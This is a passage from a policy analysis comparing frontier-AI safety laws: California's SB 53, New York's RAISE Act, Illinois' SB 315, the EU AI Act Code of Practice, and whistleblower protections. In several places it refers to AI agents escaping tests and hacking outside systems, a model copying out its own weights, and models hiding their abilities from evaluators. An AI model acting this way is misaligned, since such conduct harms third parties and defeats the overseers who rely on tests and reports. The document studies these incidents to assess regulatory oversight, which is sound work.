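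OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed the model lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said he did not find the wording ambiguous.

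In one respect the law worked as its supporters hoped. Outsiders compared a public promise with a public account of a release, found an apparent gap and got an explanation in less than a week. Breaking such a promise might now be illegal, when before 2026 it would only have been embarrassing. A court could also settle the disagreement about wording from the documents.

The disagreement about autonomy is harder to settle because it depends on tests that OpenAI designed, ran and interpreted. An independent evaluator with access to the model could have repeated them or tried better ones. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the complaint has become public. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because of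 "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He pointed out that a company can choose its own plan and change it, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

### Whether a company is bound by a text it can rewrite

Two weeks after that dispute became public, Anthropic dropped a much more prominent promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied instead on published Risk Reports and on plans for future safety work, which Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

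SB 53 allows such changes to a company's safety framework. After a material modification, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the new framework doesn't have to be as protective as the old one. As the Act is written, a company could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the weaker terms the next day, and publish the change on 31 March. It would still have to publish a transparency report at release, and it could not use that report to mislead readers about how it was managing catastrophic risk.

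A company may also keep two documents, a framework that satisfies the statute and a voluntary policy that promises more. The duty to comply and the 30-day rule apply only to the framework. A company that broke its voluntary policy could still be penalized if it had made misleading statements about how it handles catastrophic risk, but it would not be penalized for openly abandoning the policy. A developer that wants to avoid legal trouble therefore has a reason to keep its most demanding promises out of its statutory framework.

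There is a good argument for letting companies rewrite their frameworks. On the iterative view, they should revise them as they learn. If the law held every company to its first draft, those with the most ambitious frameworks would suffer most, and the next developer would promise as little as possible. A pause by one careful company might also achieve little if a less careful rival took the lead.

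A correction and a retreat can look alike on paper. Replacing a poor test with a better one is the kind of learning the iterative view depends on, but removing a promise because keeping it would hurt the company is a retreat, even if the company has sound commercial or strategic reasons. The condition about competitors is especially important because the leading developers are usually close together, so a promise to pause that applies only to a company well ahead of its rivals will seldom apply when competitive pressure is greatest.

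Because both versions were public, journalists compared them and reported what had been removed. That visibility restrains a company only if its customers, employees or investors care enough to respond. A legislature could strengthen the restraint while still letting companies revise their policies, for example by requiring notice before a weaker commitment takes effect, or an outside opinion on whether the new safeguards are adequate. SB 53 currently requires a company to keep a commitment only until it publishes a different one, and in some cases allows it to stop sooner.

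## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315: faster reports and the first required audits

In June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban similar to one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version omits the ban and takes most of its text from SB 53. Illinois followed the same template in July 2026 but added a yearly audit by an outside body. Developers don't have to report incidents to either state until 1 January 2027, so only their preparations can be examined so far.

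### What New York dropped and kept

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the June text, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The cause had to be a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. As under SB 1047, the ban would also have covered most use inside the company. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced all of this.

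| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duties | Companies that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit |
| Reportable events | Critical harm itself; also stolen weights, unrequested autonomous behaviour, failed controls or unauthorised use, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm | SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident |
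| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Recipient | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Registration | None | Compulsory for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
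| Court orders | The Attorney General could seek them | The Act provides for none |

The narrower list of reportable events matters most for the feedback loop. The June text would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights to the state within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The final law, like California's, requires no report until someone dies or is injured. Neither version might have required a report about the agent that changed settings on another team's server, and the June text might have excluded it for the same reason as SB 1047.

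The June text also covered some smaller models made by knowledge distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and can get similar abilities with much less computing. It treated the small model as a frontier model if its training cost more than $5 million. The amended law counts only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a distilled model can fall outside it.

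New York's amended law is stricter than California's in some ways. It requires a company's safety framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California asks for its approach, although the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks as identical. A New York developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. If the office accepts federal reporting rules in place of its own, companies must still send it a copy of each federal report, which California's law does not guarantee.

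### Why the final text resembles California's

In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor, compared AI without safeguards to a car with no seatbelt or airbags and asked whether parents would let a child ride in one. The comparison supports the version the Senate passed better than the one that became law, because carmakers have to install seatbelts rather than just publish a description of their approach to crashes.

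Critics said the bill could slow innovation and fragment national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied. She signed the June text on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

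New York governors can use such "chapter amendments" to rewrite a bill without vetoing it. The June text already had nearly the same clause letting companies argue that somebody else was responsible for an incident, although Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, wrote that Hochul had also softened liability by allowing this argument. The larger concession was the cut in penalties to a tenth of the original sums.

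New York also faced pressure from the White House, which had recently issued an executive order threatening lawsuits and broadband funding cuts over state AI laws, according to the privacy association IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. By adopting California's definitions, New York weakened the complaint that every state was inventing its own rules.

In the amended Act's findings, legislators justified disclosure in a way that fits the iterative view. They wrote that leading developers already publish safety frameworks, but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information, and that incident reports help people understand what AI does after release. The findings do not explain why the release ban was removed. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency more generally, calling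 it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. His argument is stronger against a fixed list of tests than against a general ban on unreasonable risk.

### A faster report about the same few events

New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't delay its report by delaying its conclusion. If its engineers had convincing evidence of a critical safety incident on Monday 4 January 2027, it would have to report to New York by Thursday 7 January and to California by 19 January. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes, citing New York's guidance, that the 24-hour warning to the police or another suitable authority does not replace the report to the state.

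A shorter reporting deadline helps only when an incident meets the legal definition of a reportable one. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois use essentially California's definition, and that no AI breakout had clearly met it by the end of November. Even if all three laws had been in force throughout 2026, the shorter deadline would probably not have led to any additional mandatory reports about those breakouts.

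Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to the businesses that deploy models and agents, because a developer may never see what goes wrong when people run its open model on their own computers. New York lets members of the public report suspected incidents, but only developers have to.

The new office could require more than the statute does. An incident report has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But the Act lets the office write rules requiring additional information, including after an incident. The office could use this power to make companies report what caused an incident and how they fixed it, which would give it information for the third and fourth steps of the loop. The wording may even be broad enough to let the office require reports of near misses, though a company could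 challenge such a rule in court.

Reports remain confidential, but the office may share them with other public bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. This could keep states from each having to investigate the same fault alone, but it would not by itself warn other developers.

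The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as its first full-time employee, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

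A large developer must register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. It must name its main owners and three contacts, and pay a share of DIGIT's costs. Registration resembles a licence, but the Act does not let DIGIT refuse one because a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year.

Hochul has also started a state research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. It will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Hochul argued that the stakes were too high "to simply take AI companies at their word", which supports independent verification more than it supports the law she negotiated. The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it cannot yet check claims about unreleased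 models.

### Illinois adds an outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify it as the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, and warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws. The three states' laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of an incident, so they differ mostly in what they then require. A company operating in all three states would have to report one critical safety incident to four offices.

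| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 |
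| Outside check | None required | None required, though a state centre will review frameworks | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Maximum sanction | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life. In Illinois, the audit requirement and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework don't begin until 2028, so the law's main additions in 2027 will be incident reports and registration.

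The law firm Akerman observed before the signing that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to judge each year whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor must also describe any material departures and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls, and recommend improvements.

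An auditor can find what a company left out of its own account. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards, it had only public documents. An auditor could have read the internal records and seen which safeguards were in place. A competent outsider with access to Boeing's files might likewise have noticed the simulator result that was missing from the FAA's analysis. Companies that expect an audit also have a reason to keep their promises before it starts.

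### What the statute leaves open

The Act gives auditors access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. It does not specify whether those materials include the model itself. An auditor who could only read a developer's test results would know whether the company had run the promised tests, but could not repeat them or try harder ones. Developers may also forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes, and require them to work on the company's premises. These limits help protect secrets, but they make it harder to re-examine an auditor's conclusion later.

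The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and the Act does not require companies to change auditors. The Act calls for auditors with demonstrated competence but does not create a body to decide who qualifies, a question California addresses separately in SB 813 and AB 1405. It also relies on generally accepted auditing standards, although there is no agreed way yet to test for severe AI risks.

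The audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, so its value depends on what the framework promises. An auditor can check whether the company kept a specific promise, but the minutes of a meeting might be enough to satisfy a vague one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the law as part of a shift towards independent verification, but the auditor need not judge whether the company's promises were adequate.

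Incident reports are outside the audit's formal scope. The auditor can check whether a company followed the procedure for identifying incidents that its framework must include, but the Act does not require anyone to search the logs for events the company missed or decided not to report. The timing also limits what an audit can correct. The Act sets no deadline for finishing one, so an audit that begins late in 2028 may not be public until 2029, when the company may have replaced the models it covered.

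Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. The two offices can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material.

If an audit finds a problem, the Act does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or let either office suspend a model. The Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, and the auditor's report would be useful evidence. As in California, the company could also respond by weakening the promise it had broken. It would still be liable for the earlier breach, but the next auditor would judge it against the weaker promise.

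## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: disclosure to a regulator that can act

The European Union's AI Act lets an authority take a dangerous model off the market, which none of the three American state laws does. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has had the power to demand documents from the companies that build the most capable models, test those models itself, restrict or recall them, and fine the companies. The Commission's AI Office does this work and also receives the companies' safety documents and incident reports.

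### A binding article and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the Act applies to developers ("providers" in the EU's terms) of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. Under the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or the harm they could do to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

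These providers must test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattack. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* shows, the legal text gives most of these duties a sentence or less.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of general-purpose models. The European Commission describes the third chapter, on safety and security, as relevant only to the small number of companies subject to Article 55. This chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into a 40-page procedure.

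A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, although the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to an annotated copy of *Article 55*. It therefore avoids the Code's forms and deadlines but must still meet the underlying duties.

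*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

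Kaplan's complaint has some basis. The Code forbids signatories from proceeding with a model whose risk is unacceptable and gives them five days to report a serious cyberattack. Neither rule appears in Article 55. But Article 55 does require companies to mitigate systemic risks, and a company could hardly claim to have done so if it released a model after judging the risks unacceptable.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

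### From safety framework to release decision

Suppose a signatory is training a model that writes software and may also be good at breaking into computer networks. The Code requires the company to have a safety framework that is at least state of the art. The framework describes how the company assesses and mitigates risks, when it will run quick interim tests, and who is responsible for what. It also estimates when a new model will exceed the highest level of risk the company's existing models have reached. SB 53 does not require this estimate. The company must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of giving it final approval.

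The framework must also set out the company's criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable, normally as tiers. For hacking, the company might define one tier as breaking into a poorly defended network without human help, and the next as doing the same to a well-defended one. It must be able to measure whether a model has reached a tier, and must describe the safeguards each tier would require. Because the criteria are written in advance, managers will find it harder to decide a week before launch that a worrying result is acceptable.

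The company then identifies the risks of this particular model. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. For each one, it runs tests, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The testers need enough time and computing power to bring out the model's full abilities, and Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly. This only partly answers the objection that models behave differently when they recognise a test, because nobody has a method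 that reliably rules such behaviour out.

Suppose the tests show that the model can break into the well-defended network. The company compares this result with its criteria and adds a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed. It could restrict the model to vetted users, train it to refuse certain requests, or monitor its use, but it must then assess the risks again and may continue only if they have become acceptable. The rule covers development and use as well as release, and the company may have to withdraw or recall a model already on the market.

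A company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so officials can read some of what the model did instead of relying on a score. The Midas Project had no such material when it challenged OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.3-Codex. The AI Office may let a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the company is acting in good faith and has already sent its reasons for proceeding.

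The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model before release. It gives them access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, because a test of the finished product may show only that the model has learned to refuse harmful requests. Illinois' law leaves open whether its auditors may examine the model.

A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a sufficient search. A company that finds no evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception could matter a great deal, since few organisations can test frontier models well and a company in a hurry has little reason to search hard.

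After release, the company must monitor the model and give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must usually update the Model Report for its most capable models every six months, or sooner if something has materially undermined the original case for release.

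### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The Code is more than a disclosure rule because a signatory has to justify its thresholds to a regulator and hold back a model that fails them. In this respect it resembles SB 1047's release ban. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company could describe weak thresholds and then release almost anything.

The Code still sets no capability cap, since it names no score, amount of compute or kind of ability that makes a model too dangerous to build. Each company sets its own criteria and judges its own model against them, so two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions. A company may also revise its criteria. If it approved weaker ones on a Monday and released a model the next day, the AI Office might not receive the new framework until the following Monday. But the Office would have the Model Report or an interim version by the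 release, and could ask why the company's view of an acceptable risk had changed. SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish a comparable change.

Competitive pressure could tempt companies to loosen their criteria for acceptable risk. Unlike Anthropic's revised policy on pausing, the Code has no exception for companies whose rivals are close behind. As a signatory, Anthropic must still hold back a model if it judges the risk unacceptable, but the effect of this requirement depends largely on whether Anthropic lets competition influence that judgement.

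On the iterative view, it makes sense to let companies set the criteria and improve them as they learn from tests and incidents. The AI Office could also compare the criteria of every signatory, which no single company can do, and press the companies with the most lenient criteria to explain them. People who hold the first-try view will be less satisfied, because a model that hides its abilities from testers could pass strict criteria as easily as lenient ones.

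### The deadlines for a serious incident

The Code sorts serious incidents into four groups, and the deadline for a first report depends on the kind of harm. The period begins when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm or contributed to it, even indirectly.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An agent permanently disables the control system of a water utility |
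| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days | An agent breaks into another company's servers |
| A person's death | 10 days | A patient dies after a model gives a hospital the wrong dose |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | A user becomes seriously ill after following a model's advice |

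The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the one for a break-in. It can take time to establish whether a model contributed to a death, while a break-in may still be in progress and may threaten others.

The first report must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and what is known about its role, and the company's response. The company must also recommend what the authorities should do, if anything. Until it has resolved the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must send a final report with a root-cause analysis that covers what the model produced, what led it to do so, and which safeguards failed or were missing.

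In the earlier example of stolen model weights, SB 53 would require no incident report until somebody was hurt. Under the Code, a signatory that discovered the theft on 3 March 2027 would owe the AI Office a first report by 8 March and an update by 5 April. If the company had taken corrective measures by 20 April, its final report would be due by 19 June. The Office could warn possible victims before they were hurt.

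These rules cover much more of the feedback loop than a duty to notify alone would. Companies must look for incidents, including in police and media reports, and give users and other companies a way to report them. They must also analyse incidents and describe the correction. A company can count an incident as resolved once it has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. The company itself decides whether it has done this, and its final report need not include an outsider's test of the repair. It doesn't owe a final report until the incident is resolved, even if that never happens, though it must keep sending updates.

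The agent that changed settings on another team's server still falls outside the four groups. It is at most a near miss, and signatories don't have to report each near miss separately. But they must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a sufficiently worrying one can require them to review the framework or update the Model Report. The AI Office would receive that update, so it can learn of a near miss even when no incident report is due, provided the company recognises its significance.

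The Code also requires signatories to take account of risk information that the AI Office or its scientific advisers send them. If one company discovered a flaw in a common training method, the Office could alert all the others, much as NASA alerts airports and airlines. The Code does not require the Office to send such alerts, and the Office has no deadline for acting.

### What the Commission can do

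Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to supply documents and other information showing that it has complied. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

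The Commission can then "request" that the provider make corrections or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and may fine a provider that fails to comply. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of yearly sales, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026. A company with $20 billion in sales could face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives the Act's overall maximum of 7%, which applies to other violations, such as prohibited uses of AI.

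The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said it sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). Mondaq reports more than 30 for the copyright requests alone. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The companies also received guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation.

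The Commission can request information without accusing a company of wrongdoing or waiting for an incident, so it can question a company that has reported nothing. Cal OES has no comparable power.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes a Euronews report that the AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside systems, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had announced no penalty.

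It is less clear whether the Commission has enough staff to use these powers well. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. If all of them dealt only with the ten or so companies that received the safety questions, each company would have about four officials. Those four would have to read the company's framework and Model Reports, follow its incidents and know enough to dispute its tests.

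The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, which lets the Commission demand information, evaluate the model and request corrective measures, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026. But most of its members have university jobs, so they can't replace permanent staff with regular access to the models.

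The power to withdraw a model also stops at the EU's borders. A company could take a model off the European market and still sell it in the United States or use it for its own research. Foreign regulators faced a similar limit when they grounded the 737 MAX in their own airspace, and the FAA followed within days. An order from Brussels might prompt other governments to look more closely, but it could also provoke a political dispute. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. For that reason, the Commission might hesitate to recall a leading American model even if it had good evidence.

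### Criticisms and the Commission's replies

The legal definition of a serious incident is narrower than the Code's four groups suggest. Fischer and Presta point out that it arguably excludes the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody died or was injured and the attack didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission says in its non-binding guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The Code includes them too, so a signatory that wants to rely on the Code has to treat them as serious incidents. A company that hasn't signed the Code could still argue that the Act didn't require a report, and only a court could decide.

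Legal experts also doubt whether the Act applies at all to several of the 2026 incidents, which began in tests, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing under real-world conditions. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during the test phase but does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports.

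Both readings have support. Article 55 favours the Commission's, because it requires providers to address risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. But an explicit exemption for testing would mean little if it ended whenever a test went wrong. The practical case for the Commission's reading is stronger than the textual one. Developers often test models with few safeguards to measure their full abilities, so a rule that begins only at release would miss one of the most dangerous periods. It could also miss a model that a company uses for its own research and never sells.

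According to Arab48, Virkkunen told reporters that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control and that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Code does cover the whole life cycle, including development before release. Whether the binding law does too depends on how courts interpret the exemption.

Secrecy is a problem even if the law covers every incident. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the Code does not require them to publish incident reports. The Act also protects the confidentiality of information that the AI Office obtains under Article 55, including trade secrets. This protection does, however, let the Office see unredacted documents that companies would never publish.

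But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company met its deadlines or whether the Office acted on a report. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about agents that had taken over pages of a German wiki, but he declined to say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). He said such reports must describe a company's proposed measures accurately and faithfully. That is reasonable, but only the Commission could check whether OpenAI's report did so. The Office could publish the date of each report, the general type of failure and whether the company had corrected it, without revealing how to repeat an attack.

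## Whistleblower protection: reports from inside when the company stays silent

Under both the American laws and the EU's, mandatory incident reporting depends on the developer deciding that something reportable has happened. If the company misses the event, plays it down or hides it, the authority receives nothing. Employees may still know about it, as people at Boeing knew about the simulator result missing from the FAA's analysis of the 737 MAX. A whistleblower law lets such people go to the authorities themselves and forbids their employer to punish them for it.

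Whistleblower protection differs from NASA's system for pilots, who need protection from the regulator when they report their own mistakes. An engineer who reports a company's mistake needs protection from the company, which controls the engineer's salary, shares and references.

### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that he refused, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute. William Saunders, who had resigned from the company that February, testified about the agreements at a Senate hearing in September. According to the San Francisco Public Press, he said that people who refused to sign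 would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not tell anyone they had done so.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Legislators can void confidentiality agreements fairly easily, but protecting warnings about lawful conduct is harder because the law has to define how dangerous the conduct must be.

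### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", defined in FindLaw's copy of the Labor Code as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that anyone working on information security might qualify too, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. But a court could read the definition to cover only a few members of a safety team.

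Covered employees may disclose that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's disclosure rules. They need reasonable cause to believe what they disclose, so an honest and sensible mistake does not remove their protection. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

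Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. LawAI considers this protection a significant gain because SB 53 created new violations to report. Suppose an accountant at a large developer learns that the company skipped a test its safety framework had promised. The law protects the accountant for telling the Attorney General, because breaking the framework is illegal. Suppose instead the accountant learns that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the company has neither broken a promise nor misled anyone about it. Only a covered employee would be protected for reporting this.

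SB 53's narrow definition of an incident also limits this protection. The developer whose agent changed settings on another team's server had no duty to report it. To be protected, an employee who told the state would have to show some other violation, such as a misleading public statement, or be a covered employee with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. The law therefore helps most when a company conceals something it had to disclose, and much less when it lawfully keeps a near miss private.

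Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Under the provision, as published by FindLaw, the company must update the employee monthly on the investigation and its response. It must also share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except where an employee has accused one of them. This could bring a concern to a board that would otherwise never hear of it. But the company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and an employee who waits a month for the first update before going to the state has waited twice that long.

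LawAI warns that a company could often work out who made an anonymous report, especially if only a small group may use the channel, and that the Act does not expressly forbid it to try. An employee also needs only good faith to use the channel, but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the retaliation section if the company identified and fired them.

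LawAI also criticizes the external channels for lacking confidentiality rules. This criticism is partly too harsh, because covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing hotline. According to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, though confidentiality after that is uncertain. A more serious problem is that, according to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee reports a grave danger that breaks no law.

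### Burden of proof and remedies

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the developer's action. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees because the developer holds most of the records about its motives.

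A court can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the rules, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An employee who wins may also recover attorney's fees, which matters when, as Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whom Google had fired, said at the 2024 Senate hearing, "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money".

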